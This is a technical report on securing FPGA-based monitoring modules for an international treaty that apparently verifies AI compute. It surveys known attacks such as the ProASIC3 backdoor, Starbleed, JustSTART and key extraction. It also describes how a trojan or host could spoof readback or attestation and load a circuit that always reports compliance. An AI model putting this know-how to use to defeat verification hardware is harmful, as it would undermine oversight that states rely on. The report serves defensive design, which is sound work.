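A fab could add a hidden second key to the chip without knowing anything about the treaty circuit. The chip would then accept any bitstream signed with that key. Once the modules are installed, whoever holds the key could write a circuit that always reports compliance and load it in place of the agreed one. Configuring the chip after fabrication does not prevent this attack, because the attacker can wait until then to load the false circuit.

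### From power-up to a running circuit

An SRAM-based FPGA repeats the whole loading sequence each time it powers on. *JustSTART* (Ender, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) describes the sequence in Xilinx's UltraScale and UltraScale+ families.

The owner can burn fuses, which are permanent one-bit settings, to make the chip require that the file be encrypted, signed, or both. At power-up the chip fetches the file through one of five interfaces, usually from a memory chip on the board. A signed file contains the developer's public key and a signature. The chip hashes the public key, compares the result with a hash stored in its fuses, and then uses the key to check the signature. The developer keeps the private key, so nobody can forge a signature using only what is stored in the chip.

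Decryption needs a secret key inside the chip, stored either in fuses or in a small battery-backed memory. According to lecture slides from TU Graz (2021), the chip offers no way to read out the key from either one, and Xilinx considers the battery-backed memory more secure because the chip can erase it when it detects tampering. Intel's *Security Overview for SDM-Based FPGA Devices* (2025) specifies different keys for encryption and authentication.

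The configuration logic then writes the cells and starts the circuit. Depending on the settings, it also blocks readback and the debug port.

| Step | What the parties can observe | What they cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the file | Every bit that leaves the memory chip | Whether the chip also accepts files by another route |
| Retrieve the key | That files encrypted with the right key load | Whether the chip holds other keys |
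| Check the signature | That the chip rejects badly signed files | Whether another key or command gets past the check |
| Decrypt and write the cells | How the finished circuit behaves | Whether every cell holds the agreed bit |
| Lock the ports | That the documented commands stop working | Whether undocumented ones still work |

The first step, loading the bitstream into the chip, is the easiest to watch. Drimer considers copying the bitstream during loading the most common security weakness of SRAM-based FPGAs, because it takes only a logic analyser and a competent technician. This weakness is useful for a treaty, since inspectors from both sides can record what enters the chip.

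### How far outsiders can test it

The configuration logic communicates through a set of registers, which each store a command, a setting or a status. Xilinx's format has room for 32, but the public documentation covers only 20. Ender and colleagues explored the others by fuzzing, which means feeding a system huge numbers of slightly altered inputs and watching for unexpected behavior. They found at least one undocumented register. Some values written to it froze the chip until they cut the power, and others marked the battery-backed key for deletion. They also found an undocumented test mode that appears in a Xilinx patent. Often they could not determine the purpose of these features, even though they could see their effects.

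Testing like this cannot cover everything. One UltraScale board could try about two million bitstreams a day, so trying every value of a single 32-bit register would take more than five years. A larger group of older boards could do it in about four months. If only one 128-bit key unlocks a hidden function, trying keys will not find it, however many boards are used.

### A test port or a back door?

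Actel, later part of Microsemi, sold the flash-based ProASIC3 FPGA for military and industrial use and stated that nobody could read a configuration back out of it, because the chip had no circuit for doing so. In *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip*, Skorobogatov and Woods (2012) reported that the chip did have this function, reached through undocumented commands on the test port and protected by a 128-bit key. They recovered the key in about a day by measuring tiny variations in the chip's power use with equipment they had designed. They estimated that standard equipment would have needed about 2,000 years. With the key, they could read the configuration and rewrite protected memory.

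Schneier (2012), in *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips*, reprints the exchange that followed. Microsemi replied that the test facility was disabled in all shipped chips, that entering it required the customer's own passcode, and that the highest security setting blocked passcodes altogether. The researchers answered that four product families shared the same hidden key, and that the chip would demand the customer's passcode as well only if the customer set a special fuse, which Microsemi had not told customers about. They said their method could also extract the passcode.

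Many press reports blamed China. Robert Graham rejected this in Errata Security's *Bogus story* (2012), and Skorobogatov says he and Woods never claimed it. Graham thought the function was probably a debugging feature. In a second post, *Chinese/military backdoor* (2012), he suggested that both sides might be right if the researchers had tested chips on which the customer had not switched on the strongest protection. But he criticised Microsemi for not addressing the main finding, that readback existed at all.

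Skorobogatov writes in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research* that Microsemi later confirmed that the function was the factory test interface, so only the intent is in dispute. The researchers call the function a deliberate back door, partly because traces of it appear in Actel's design software. Those traces show that Actel's engineers knew about the function, but not that they meant it to defeat customers' security. The researchers also had an interest in promoting a scanning technique that Woods's employer licenses.

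For a treaty, Actel's intent matters less than the effect, because a host with the key could have read or replaced the circuit either way. No update can remove the function. Skorobogatov says owners can make the attack slower and more expensive, but only a new chip design would end it.

Graham also argued that a fab would find it extremely hard to add such a complex function to someone else's design, but could easily flip a bit that the vendor had set to disable an existing one. Every FPGA needs some factory test circuitry, so a fab that wants a back door may need to change only a connection or two, which inspectors could easily miss in an image of the chip.

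### Keys read from the outside

Several teams have extracted keys without relying on a hidden function. In *Read The Free Bitstream*, Moradi, Barenghi and colleagues (2011) reported recovering all three decryption keys of Xilinx's Virtex-II Pro from measurements of a single power-up. In *On the Power of Optical Contactless Probing*, Tajik, Lohrke and colleagues (2017) attacked the bitstream decryption of a more recent Xilinx FPGA. They used optical instruments that chipmakers use for debugging, which can observe a working circuit through the back of the chip.

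The battery-backed memory that Xilinx recommends is also vulnerable. In *Key Extraction Using Thermal Laser Stimulation*, Lohrke, Tajik and colleagues used a laser to attack it on an UltraScale chip. They told Xilinx in December 2017 and warned that chips from Intel and Microsemi, and in principle any chip that stores secrets in SRAM, were vulnerable to the same attack.

These attacks need physical access. A commercial customer may be able to rule that out, but under a treaty the host has access because the module is in its building. A stolen decryption key does limited damage if the chip also requires a valid signature on the bitstream. The key that signs the module's reports matters more. Each module needs its own signing key, because if all modules shared one, the host could take one module apart in a laboratory, extract the key, and forge reports for the rest.

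### Starbleed and JustSTART

Starbleed, an attack on Xilinx's 7-Series and Virtex-6 FPGAs that became public in 2020, needs no laboratory. *The Unpatchable Silicon*, by Ender, Moradi and Paar, showed that an attacker with the encrypted bitstream and access to a configuration port can make the chip decrypt the bitstream piece by piece, without learning the key. The attack works because the chip acts on some decrypted commands before checking that they are genuine.

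The attacker can also alter the circuit, which matters more for a treaty than the loss of secrecy. Paar says in the Horst Görtz Institute for IT Security's *Critical Starbleed vulnerability in FPGA chips identified* that only replacing the chip fixes the vulnerability and that an attack may be possible remotely. Moradi told All About Circuits that Xilinx had worked closely with the researchers during the disclosure.

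This is awkward for a treaty because the 7-Series is otherwise attractive. It includes the largest FPGAs whose bitstream format volunteers have documented, as well as the Virtex-7 used in the hashing estimate for the traffic gateway.

Xilinx's later UltraScale families can check a signature before they decrypt anything. The chip has to store the whole file during the check, and a separate buffer would take too much space, so it puts the design in the fabric, in the same cells where it will later run. Ender and colleagues found that an attacker can get the chip to start this unchecked design without running the check, even if the owner has burned the fuse that requires signatures. They named the flaw JustSTART. In the simplest of the three searches that found it, their software tried 32,768 files in 17 hours and flagged two.

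Ender and colleagues reported the flaw to Xilinx on 27 February 2023. The company acknowledged the report a day later and agreed to update its public documentation. It cannot patch the chips, but owners can protect themselves by burning the fuse that makes the chip refuse unencrypted files. The researchers tried to extend the attack to encrypted designs and failed. An owner of these chips needs to enforce both signatures, which protect against Starbleed, and encryption, which protects against JustSTART.

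On UltraScale chips, the parties would have to encrypt the treaty circuit as well as sign it, even though both sides have reviewed it and it doesn't need to be secret. They would then have to agree on who controls both the encryption key and the signing key.

JustSTART also weakens Trimberger's argument that the features protecting the bitstream are small enough to verify completely. Xilinx had the full design of this logic and still shipped the flaw in two chip families, and outsiders found it using only the chip and public documents.

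None of these cases involved sabotage by a fab. The greater worry is that a dishonest vendor could plant a similar flaw and, if anyone found it, call it a mistake. A lack of reported flaws is also little reassurance. *A Systematic Literature Review on Vulnerabilities, Mitigation Techniques, and Attacks* (2025) found no datasets of officially catalogued FPGA vulnerabilities for the period it covered, and suggests that such flaws are poorly documented.

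### Chips that include a processor

Many FPGAs have a hard processor on the same chip, which often starts first and then configures the fabric. In that case, the parties must also trust the processor's secure boot, in which it checks its own software before running it.

Jacob and colleagues showed in 2017 that a malicious circuit in the fabric can interfere with secure boot, because the processor and the fabric share access to memory. A harmful block in the gateware could therefore compromise software that had passed every review. In 2019 the security company F-Secure published a way to bypass the encryption-only secure-boot mode of Xilinx's Zynq UltraScale+. A treaty module could avoid these problems by using an FPGA without a hard processor. If the module needs a processor, its designers can build a simple one from LUTs, as Huang did for Precursor.

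### Building on a chip with known flaws

Huang chose a 7-Series FPGA for Precursor partly because many researchers had already attacked it. In his security assessment on the Bunnie Studios blog, he writes that they had analysed its key storage and encryption engine down to individual gates and had reported no secret access for law enforcement and no hidden key stores. He prefers a chip with well-understood weaknesses to one that merely has no known exploits.

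Starbleed was one of those weaknesses, and Huang's team reproduced it. They also tried the countermeasure its discoverers had suggested, which uses a signal from the chip to trigger deletion of the key, and found several easy ways around it. Huang concluded that Precursor's resistance to tampering was only as strong as the glue over its memory chip and debug port.

The glue is a clear epoxy that users apply themselves, since sealing the device in the factory would stop them from inspecting the board first. They draw something memorable on a small piece of tissue paper and set it in the wet epoxy, so an intruder who breaks the seal would have to reproduce the drawing. Before it is sealed, the device generates its own encryption key, burns it into fuses and re-encrypts its bitstream, so no factory handles the key.

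Huang chose to store the key in fuses, although a battery-backed key is harder to steal because any cut in power during an attack can erase it. A separate oversight in the 7-Series means that a chip using a battery-backed key must also accept unencrypted bitstreams, which makes loading the circuit less secure.

He expects that a well-equipped laboratory could extract the secrets of a stolen Precursor within hours, but would probably destroy the device in the process, so the owner would notice. This is reasonable protection for someone who carries the device every day. But a treaty module stays with the party most likely to attack it, and the verifier sees the seal only during visits. A seal also doesn't show whether someone has measured the chip's power use or radio emissions without opening the case.

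Some of Huang's method would carry over. Inspectors from both states could examine the open board, watch the module generate its key, and each add their own mark to the epoxy. The seal would then have to last until the next inspection, and inspectors would need to visit immediately if a module stopped responding before then.

### Why reading the configuration back proves little

The verifier can also read the configuration back from the chip and compare it with the agreed bitstream. If the readback is accurate, this reveals whether someone has loaded a different file. But the chip's configuration logic produces the readback, and the fab may have sabotaged that logic.

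Suppose a trojan in this logic changes the two-bit match check from 1001 to 1111 as the bitstream loads. To pass the readback, it only has to turn the two altered bits back into 0s on their way out. For this it needs the positions of those two bits, not a copy of the agreed bitstream. The ProASIC3 model that Skorobogatov and Woods tested has 1,913,600 configuration bits. In a chip of that size, one position fits in 21 bits, so the trojan would need 42 bits of memory. The fab cannot know the positions in advance, but someone could send them to the trojan after the treaty design is public.

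SACHa, a self-attestation scheme published in 2019, uses a small circuit in the fabric to read the configuration of the whole FPGA, including the circuit's own, and send the verifier a checksum made with a secret key. The verifier includes a fresh random number in each request so that the module cannot reuse an old answer. A scheme like this can also fill unused configuration cells with random data, which leaves a substituted circuit no room to store a copy of the expected contents.

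This is a good defence against a host that has loaded its own circuit onto a chip that has no trojan, for example through a flaw like JustSTART. It does not help against the trojan with two altered bits. The attesting circuit reads the cells through an internal port of the same configuration logic, so the trojan can also replace the altered bits with the expected values in that readout, and the checksum still matches. The scheme assumes that the port returns the cells' true contents and that the chip contains no hidden memory, and both assumptions depend on the vendor and the fab.

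On UltraScale chips, any circuit in the fabric can use the internal port to read the configuration, even if the bitstream was encrypted. The attesting circuit needs this access, but a trojan in a purchased design block could use it to copy the whole design, including any keys it contains.

The module's behaviour is harder to fake, because the verifier can test it with pairs of hashes that do not match. A check that stores 1111 will wrongly approve the first pair, revealing the tampering. A trojan can pass this test only by staying inactive until it receives a signal.

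### Controlling what reaches the chip

The parties can avoid depending on the FPGA's own signature check by placing a loader, a small separate chip, between the FPGA and the memory that stores the bitstream. At every power-up, the loader hashes the bitstream and passes it on only if the hash is correct. The host and the verifier could each supply a loader and connect the two in series, so that a bitstream needs the approval of both.

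This would stop attacks like Starbleed and JustSTART, which require an altered file. It would also make the fab's hidden key much less useful, because an attacker who has it would still need to get a second bitstream into the chip. The trojan could receive one through the network pins, but the fab would then have to connect those pins to the configuration logic, which is a larger change to the silicon. The loaders only help if the sealed enclosure protects the wires between them and the FPGA, and if the other configuration interfaces are closed. Even then, the parties depend on the FPGA to write the bits it receives.

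Another idea is to build the decryption engine out of LUTs, so that its owner can replace it when someone finds a flaw. Ender and colleagues mention such a design, but it relies on the fixed logic to authenticate the replaceable engine, and JustSTART skips that authentication step.

A fuse can close debug ports, but the parties then rely on fixed logic to keep them closed. The ProASIC3's strongest setting, a permanent lock, was vulnerable to attacks that deliberately cause errors in the chip, according to Skorobogatov and Woods. It is more convincing to leave the test port's contacts unconnected when the chip is packaged, as one commenter on Schneier's post suggests. The parties would have to finish all port-based tests before packaging, and could not use the port later to investigate a fault.

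The ProASIC3's hidden commands worked even though it is a flash-based FPGA, which needs no reloading at power-up. Skorobogatov and Woods also recovered the configuration from chips that had been erased, because the cells kept faint traces of their old contents. The parties would therefore have to destroy any retired module whose configuration had ever contained a key.

Antifuse FPGAs offer the strongest protection against later changes, but someone who could still apply the programming voltage might add new links. After the joint programming session, the parties would have to cut the supply of that voltage inside the sealed enclosure.

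## Who may reconfigure a treaty module, and how would both sides authorise it?

Loading the circuit after manufacture makes sabotage harder for the fab, but it lets whoever controls the loading replace the treaty circuit with one that always reports compliance, which nobody can do with an ASIC. This requires only a bitstream that the module accepts, not a trojan. A module that cannot be reconfigured after installation avoids this danger, but its bugs cannot be fixed.

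*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* tries to resolve the dilemma by requiring that a device accept an update if, and only if, enough stakeholders named in advance have approved it. The number of approvals needed can depend on the type of update. Replacing the whole system might need a supermajority, while changing a setting within an agreed range might need a smaller majority. Changing the approval rules themselves, for example by adding a signer, should need at least as much approval as any other update. Otherwise, a small majority could change the rules to take full control.

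### Who would approve updates?

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by the same two authors, expects the approvers to be a few major states or blocs. Smaller states could form a bloc that acts as one approver. Each device would receive the approvers' public keys during assembly. In the basic version, every approver must sign every update. Adding approvers makes the process harder to abuse but slower. Because a new restriction needs everyone's consent, the approver most willing to take risks determines how strict the rules can be.

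The alternative is a vote in which any $k$ of $n$ signatures are enough to authorise an update. A state can then block an update only if it holds more than $n-k$ votes. Under a three-of-five rule, a state needs three votes to block an update, which is also enough to pass one alone, so two rivals cannot both have a veto.

Aarne and Petrie expect major states to demand some form of veto. Without one, other states could pass rules that slow down a type of chip used mainly by one country. A host also has reason to want a veto, because a majority could otherwise approve a circuit that leaks its model weights.

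### A joint update, step by step

Suppose that the module miscounts packets of an unusual length. Two states could fix the bug as follows.

1. One side proposes a change to the gateware and explains it, and both sides' engineers review it.
2. Each side builds the bitstream on its own computers, using a reproducible build and a placement seed that they generated together.
3. They compare hashes and investigate any difference.
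4. Each side signs a short record containing the hash, the version number, the module type and an expiry date. If every module has its own placement, the record lists a hash for each.
5. The module checks the signatures and the file's hash.
6. It compares the version number with a stored counter and rejects anything older.
7. It restarts, then signs a statement of the version it is running. The statement includes a fresh random number from the verifier.
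8. Both sides add the signed record and the module's statement to a public log.

Petrie and Aarne's sample code for the fifth step ignores signatures from unknown signers and counts each signer only once, so a state cannot reach the threshold by signing twice. They also recommend signatures that a future quantum computer could not forge.

A signature proves that a state approved an update, but proving that it has not secretly approved another would take evidence from every device holding its signing key. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping the key in a device that numbers everything it signs and will not sign conflicting updates, though they leave the details to further research. A public log at least makes a secret update riskier, because if the module reports its version accurately, that version will be missing from the log.

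### Stopping a return to an old version

If version 7 of the configuration file has a bug that lets the host hide traffic, both states' signatures on it remain valid after version 8 is released, and the host could try to reload version 7. Rollback protection blocks the reload by storing a version number in secure memory and rejecting any file with a lower number.

This is awkward on an SRAM-based FPGA, which may have nowhere on the chip to keep a changing number while the power is off. Devic, Torres and Badrignans (2010) point out in *Secure Protocol Implementation for Remote Bitstream Update Preventing Replay Attacks on FPGA* that earlier schemes for encrypting bitstreams and checking their integrity did not detect the replay of an old bitstream. Their protocol needs an FPGA with built-in permanent memory. Fuses are another option. Baker and colleagues suggest them for a related job, counting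 the records that an AI chip has signed, because a burnt fuse cannot be restored. Changing the placement every month for five years would use only 60 counts.

Rollback protection also makes it harder to undo a bad update. If version 8 turns out to be worse than version 7, both states have to sign the old circuit again as version 9, and by then one of them may refuse.

A module that cannot revert to an earlier version can still be running an outdated one. Aarne and Petrie warn that a state could delay an update until its rivals have installed it, and would then be the only one able to break the new rules. Signed statements of the running version would reveal the delay, unless the state claims that some of its devices were lost in transit.

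### Where the joint check could sit

The configuration logic of a stock FPGA usually checks one signature against one key, in a format chosen by the vendor. It has no command to accept a file only if both states have signed it. A threshold signature scheme can work around this by splitting one signing key into shares, so that a set number of shareholders must cooperate to produce a signature. The result looks like any other signature, so the chip can check it in the usual way.

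Suppose a secret key is the number 7, split into shares so that any two of three officials can recover it. The shares are the heights of the line $y=7+3x$ at $x=1$, $2$ and $3$, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two of these points fix the line, which crosses the vertical axis at 7. One point isn't enough, because a line through it could cross the axis at any value. Real schemes use much larger numbers and modular arithmetic, in which values wrap around. In a threshold signature, each official uses a share to compute part of the signature, and the parts are then combined, so nobody assembles the whole key. The states would also have to generate the shares jointly, because anyone who chose the line alone would know the key.

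The two states could burn the hash of such a joint public key into the FPGA's fuses. They would still depend on the chip's own signature check, which could have flaws like JustSTART. A threshold signature also may not show who took part, which would make it a less useful record than two separate signatures.

The check could instead run in the pair of loaders between the memory chip and the FPGA, if each state's loader also held that state's public key and a version counter. This suits rivals because each relies on its own loader to enforce its veto, but it adds two chips, each of which the other side has to inspect.

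### Drimer and Kuhn's protocol

The check can also go in a third place, the gateware. *A Protocol for Secure Remote Updates of FPGA Configurations* (Drimer and Kuhn, 2009) describes an update check that works on existing FPGAs because it sits entirely in the user's circuit. The running circuit receives its own replacement and writes it to the external memory chip, and the configuration logic loads it at the next restart. *Security for volatile FPGAs* (Drimer, 2009) gives the details.

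An update server opens the session by sending a random number, the expected chip identity and version, and an upper limit for a counter. The module adds one to this counter, which it keeps in the memory chip, and replies with its identity, its version and the new count. Every message carries an authentication code, a checksum that only holders of a secret key can compute. From the module's reply onwards, each code also covers the one before it, so an attacker cannot replay messages recorded in an earlier session. The upper limit prevents an attacker from running the counter to its maximum value or wearing out the memory.

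The server then sends the bitstream in blocks. The module stores each block as it arrives, except the last, which it stores only after verifying the code for the whole file. The last block contains the checksum that the configuration logic requires, so the chip will not load an incomplete file. If the memory has room for two bitstreams, the old one stays until the new one is complete, so a lost connection does not leave the module without a circuit.

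A treaty would need a different arrangement of keys. The protocol is designed for one server that shares a secret key with the module, and anyone with that key can issue updates and forge the module's replies. The key is also in the bitstream, which both states have to review. The module could instead hold both states' public keys, which do not need to be secret, and withhold the last block until it has both signatures. It would sign its replies with its own private key.

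Drimer also suggests storing a fallback circuit that the module never overwrites, for use when both other copies are damaged. In a treaty module, a host could always force a return to this old version by deliberately damaging the newer copies.

The protocol cannot stop the configuration logic from loading an old bitstream if an attacker can reach the memory chip or the configuration port. Drimer therefore requires either a tamper-proof enclosure around the FPGA, the memory and the wires between them, or regular attestation to a central server. The protocol also cannot stop the host from cutting the connection, but updates do not need a permanent one. In an offline version, a technician carries a small device that holds the bitstream and precomputed messages but no secret keys, and treaty inspectors could do the same.

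The check that both sides have authorised an update is part of the circuit that the update replaces, so one bad update could remove the check and end joint control. Reviewers must confirm that every new version still contains it. The architecture in *Secure, remote, dynamic reconfiguration of FPGAs* (2014) would make this easier, since a fixed partition handles the secure communication and only a second partition changes.

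### Taking away the vendor's key

A joint check achieves little if the vendor can still sign updates alone. Baker and colleagues note that the hardware vendor usually decides which system software a chip may run. If the parties do not trust the vendor, they may be able to transfer this authority to a chosen verifier through key revocation, which makes a device stop accepting a particular key. Baker and colleagues consider revocation necessary when the parties distrust a chip's designer, and note that cryptographic systems commonly include it already.

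The new authority has to be joint, because if it were transferred to the verifier alone, the host would fear the verifier's updates. Revocation also works only on keys that the parties know about, and only if the chip carries out the command. It would not disable a second key that a fab had hidden in the silicon.

The parties must also decide who may revoke a signing key. Each state can safely be allowed to revoke its own key without the other's consent. A state could freeze updates by falsely reporting a theft, but it could do that anyway by refusing to sign. Neither state should be able to revoke the other's key, because it might then become the only signer. A replacement key should need approval from both sides or a signature from a backup key that the owner registered at the start.

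If two rival states hold shares of a threshold signing key and one steals the other's share, only revoking the public key is enough. Generating new shares for the same public key seems easier, since an old share does not work with a new one. But this remedies the theft only if the other shareholders destroy their old shares. A state that has stolen its rival's share can keep its own old share and use both to go on producing valid signatures.

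### How many signatures?

Suppose each key has an independent 5% chance of being stolen, and each signer has an independent 5% chance of being unavailable when an update is urgent. If two signers must both approve, the chance that a thief has both keys is $0.05^2=0.25\%$. The chance that the update fails because at least one signer is unavailable is $1-0.95^2=9.75\%$.

If any three of five signers are enough, a thief needs at least three keys:

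$$10(0.05)^3(0.95)^2+5(0.05)^4(0.95)+(0.05)^5\approx0.12\%$$

The update fails only if at least three signers are unavailable, which also has a probability of 0.12%. On these figures three-of-five is better in both respects, and it would be the obvious choice for a company guarding against thieves and accidents.

The calculation assumes that thefts and absences are independent, which is wrong for rival states. A state can choose when to be absent, so it might sign a harmless bug fix within a day but refuse every update that would expose something it is hiding. One state may also control several keys. If each rival holds two of the five keys and a neutral party holds the last, either rival needs only one more. The chance that it can steal at least one of the other three is $1-0.95^3$, or about 14%. If it instead persuades the neutral party to sign, the other rival cannot stop the update.

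A better rule gives each state three keys and requires each to sign with two of them. Each state then keeps its veto even if one of its keys is stolen or one of its officials is absent.

| Rule | Outsider forges an update | One state forges an update | Accident blocks an update | Veto for each state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of two | 0.25% | 5% | 9.75% | Yes |
| Three of five, split two, two and one | 0.12% | 14% | 0.12% | No |
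| Two of three from each state | 0.005% | 0.7% | 1.4% | Yes |

These figures are still valid only if thefts within a state are independent. If all three officials keep their keys in the same model of device in the same ministry, one break-in may expose all three keys.

### How easy should updates be?

No arrangement of keys can force a state to sign. The treaty therefore also has to settle how much depends on fresh signatures.

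| Rule | What it protects against | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | Anyone replacing the circuit | Every flaw is permanent |
| Updates with a veto | Changes that one side opposes | Either side can preserve a flaw that helps it |
| Narrow emergency patches | Delay when a flaw is urgent | A patch may do more than its author admits |
| Expiry unless renewed | Modules that stay on an old version | Refusing to renew becomes a weapon |

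An emergency patch could need fewer signatures if the module limits what it can change. The simplest patch changes a setting, such as the list of packet types the module rejects. A larger patch could replace one isolated block of logic. Drimer describes a method by Huffmire and colleagues that surrounds a block with a "moat" of unused logic and lets signals cross only at agreed points. Software then checks the bitstream to confirm no other wire crosses the moat. But a patch inside the moat could still corrupt whatever the block computes, so a single state should not be able to load a patch into the part that hashes traffic or signs reports. It would be safer to let either side suspend the module without the other's consent and require an immediate visit by inspectors.

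In Aarne and Petrie's basic version, each update expires after perhaps three months, measured by a clock in the device, and the device then locks, which puts pressure on everyone to stay up to date. The first versions might last only a month, because they are likely to have more bugs. Because devices need a newly signed update to keep working, an approver could demand concessions in return for its signature. An approver that had found a way around its own devices could refuse to sign and shut down everyone else's.

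Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a majority of approvers, or even a single one, extend the current version. If one signature is enough, a state can agree to a stricter update and secretly extend the old version in some of its data centres. A majority rule lets any two of three approvers put pressure on the third, but with only two approvers it requires both signatures, just as a unanimity rule would.

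Expiry hurts the host if the data centre's traffic runs through the module, but it hurts the verifier if the module only monitors. The side that isn't hurt gains leverage by refusing to renew. Baker and colleagues mention a compromise for AI chips that need regular licences. A few known chips belonging to the host would grant the licences, and the verifier would monitor all communication with them, so it would see every renewal but could not prevent any.

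Another option is a permanent fallback, a minimal set of functions that the device returns to after expiry and that no update can revoke. This reduces the pressure on the state that needs a signature. However, Petrie and Aarne warn that nobody can patch a security flaw in the fallback without the users' cooperation.

### A flaw that one side will not fix

Proposing a patch reveals the flaw to the other side. If the verifier proposes a fix for a packet format that escapes hashing, the host learns which format to use and can exploit it during the review. The host can prolong the review by asking for more tests or withholding its signature. The verifier may therefore prefer to stay silent and gather evidence of anyone using the flaw, but its own reports are unreliable in the meantime.

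If the flaw leaks the host's data, the roles are reversed. The host wants a quick fix, while the verifier may suspect that the patch hides something or may benefit from the leak. If the host disconnects the module to protect itself, it looks as if it has something to hide.

A dispute is more dangerous if the module also enforces limits on what AI chips can do. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that secretly finds a flaw affecting many devices and then vetoes every fix. That state can escape the limits on its own chips while its rivals' chips stay restricted. They think even the possibility could make such an agreement unacceptable to key states. If modules only report, a state that detects cheating can stop complying at once, so the cheater gains less of a lead.

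The parties can limit the damage by agreeing on the response before any flaw appears. For example, if they have not signed a fix within 14 days of a proposal, the treaty could treat reports from the affected modules as missing and give inspectors access to the host's stored traffic until the dispute ends. Refusing to sign would then bring more intrusive inspection, so a host that is hiding something would have less reason to use its veto. If the flaw is a leak, the treaty could also let the host disconnect the module as soon as inspectors arrive.

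## What do US defence programmes do to assure FPGAs, and does it carry over to a treaty?

The US military depends on chips from factories it does not control. Kidd and colleagues report that the F-35 fighter and the Javelin anti-tank missile both use FPGAs, which the Pentagon buys from commercial vendors whose fabs are mostly foreign-owned. A treaty verifier has much the same problem, but unlike the military, which keeps its devices, it has to leave its module in the host's building.

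The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects American military systems, has published a guide for each of three levels of FPGA assurance. *DoD Microelectronics* (2022) covers level 1, *DoD Microelectronics* (February 2023) covers level 2, and *DoD Microelectronics* (June 2023) covers level 3.

In its guides, NSA puts little trust in the fab. It writes that most FPGA fabs have no loyalty to American goals, and that its experts could think of feasible attacks on every countermeasure they had considered for the fabrication stage. The guides therefore rely heavily on inspecting finished chips. NSA mentions that a programme can load its circuit away from the fab, but only to explain why the guides leave out threats to the design's secrecy, and it never argues that late loading makes sabotage by the fab unlikely. This doesn't refute Trimberger's argument,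 but a very experienced buyer of FPGAs evidently does not think the argument is enough.

### From trusted factories to measured evidence

The Pentagon earlier tried to assure chips by controlling the factories that made them. Under the Trusted Foundry programme, which began in 2004, IBM made sensitive chips in secured American plants, and a defence agency accredited other suppliers. This worked for custom chips but did little for commercial FPGAs, whose vendors mostly used fabs in Asia. The programme's dependence on one firm became clear in 2015, when IBM transferred its chip plants to GlobalFoundries, a company owned by the government of Abu Dhabi.

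That same year the Pentagon set up the Joint Federated Assurance Center (JFAC), a network of government laboratories that help defence programmes check hardware and software. Its members from the NSA, Air Force, Navy and Army worked together on the FPGA guides. The guides are part of an approach called quantifiable assurance, which bases trust in a chip on evidence about the chip itself rather than on where it was made.

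The older approach is still in use. The guides let programmes run design software or assemble boards in accredited facilities, and in 2023 the Pentagon signed a ten-year contract with GlobalFoundries worth up to $3.1 billion. NSA slightly revised the level 1 guide in May 2024. In 2025 Kidd and colleagues proposed using the military guidance as a basis for civilian standards.

### How the levels work

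A level describes the attacks that a programme must withstand, using five characteristics.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | One easy point, such as a foreign supplier or an uncleared employee | A difficult point, such as one employee with a security clearance | Several difficult points across the supply chain |
| Technology | Public tools and research | Proven methods that are not on the market | Methods that research suggests are feasible |
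| Investment | Under 6 person-years | About 50 person-years | A national priority for a state |
| Value of effect | Disables or takes over the system | Plants a weakness for later use | Degrades performance |
| Targetability | The attacker controls the target and the timing | Reaches only some systems, which the attacker cannot choose | Blind, with results that are hard to predict |

Each level includes the threats from the levels below it. From left to right, attacks require more difficult access, more advanced technology and more investment, while offering the attacker less value and targetability. A level 3 programme therefore has to consider even expensive attacks that may achieve little.

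Targetability is a useful way to compare attacks on a treaty module. If a fab scatters trojans across the fabric and every module has its own placement, the fab will compromise some modules but cannot choose which. This attack fits level 2. A hidden second key in the configuration logic fits level 1, because its holder can choose which module to attack and when.

A countermeasure counts only if it makes an attack take more effort than the level covers. At level 1, for example, raising the effort from three person-years to five doesn't count, because the threshold is six. Disguising the design doesn't count either, since NSA says that attackers have historically found ways around it quickly. At level 3, the effort required would have to be daunting even for a state, and NSA admits that complete protection is sometimes impossible.

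The scale fits a treaty badly in one respect. It counts a foreign company in the supply chain as an easy point of access, but only level 3 assumes an attacker with a state's full resources. A rival state with its own vendors and fabs has both the access and the resources, so a treaty module would need level 3 protection against an opponent that is already inside the supply chain.

### The ten threats

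All three guides draw on the same catalogue of ten threats, and each has a close equivalent for a treaty module.

| | Threat | Example for a treaty module |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known flaw in the FPGA or its software | The host uses Starbleed to alter the circuit |
| 2 | Malicious counterfeit | The fab adds logic to some of the chips |
| 3 | Compromised design cycle | An engineer weakens the test plan to hide a trojan |
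| 4 | Compromised assembly or key loading | The board maker installs a different key |
| 5 | Compromised design block from another firm | A purchased hash circuit leaks data |
| 6 | Swapped configuration file | The host loads a circuit that always reports compliance |
| 7 | Substituted design software | Someone replaces one state's copy of the toolchain |
| 8 | FPGA family altered during its design | The vendor's engineer adds a hidden command |
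| 9 | Compromised ready-made board | The board has an extra connection to the debug port |
| 10 | Vendor's design software altered during development | The official toolchain is corrupt, so both states' copies are too |

Level 1 requires protection against eight of these. It leaves out threats 8 and 10, which arise while the vendor is designing its chips or writing its software.

### What a higher level adds

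Counterfeits, swapped configuration files and substituted design software show how the requirements grow.

| Threat | Level 1 | Level 2 adds | Level 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit | Check the chip's cryptographic identity or inspect a random sample | Do both, and guard against a dishonest inspector | No chip without a cryptographic identity or a substitute, and allow for several dishonest insiders |
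| Swapped configuration file | Authenticate the file at every load and disable test pins | Use public-key signatures and a mechanism that has passed a security evaluation | Use a mechanism that the Pentagon has evaluated |
| Substituted design software | Compare the software's hash with one signed by the vendor | Use only cleared staff | Check the software's output as well |

NSA uses "counterfeit" broadly, to include a chip from the genuine fab with malicious logic added. At level 1 it is concerned only about chips from unauthorised fabs, which a cryptographic identity can expose. The chip holds a private key that nobody can read out. The buyer sends the chip a fresh random number, the chip signs the number, and the buyer checks the signature against a public key supplied by the vendor.

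That test cannot detect changes made by the authorised fab, because the altered chip still has a genuine key. It also misses a second die hidden in the package. Level 2 therefore always requires physical inspection too. If the laboratory cannot image the whole die, it opens small windows covering at least 1% of the surface, mostly over fixed parts such as the configuration logic, transceivers and key storage. Those are also the parts that a fab can attack without knowing the treaty circuit.

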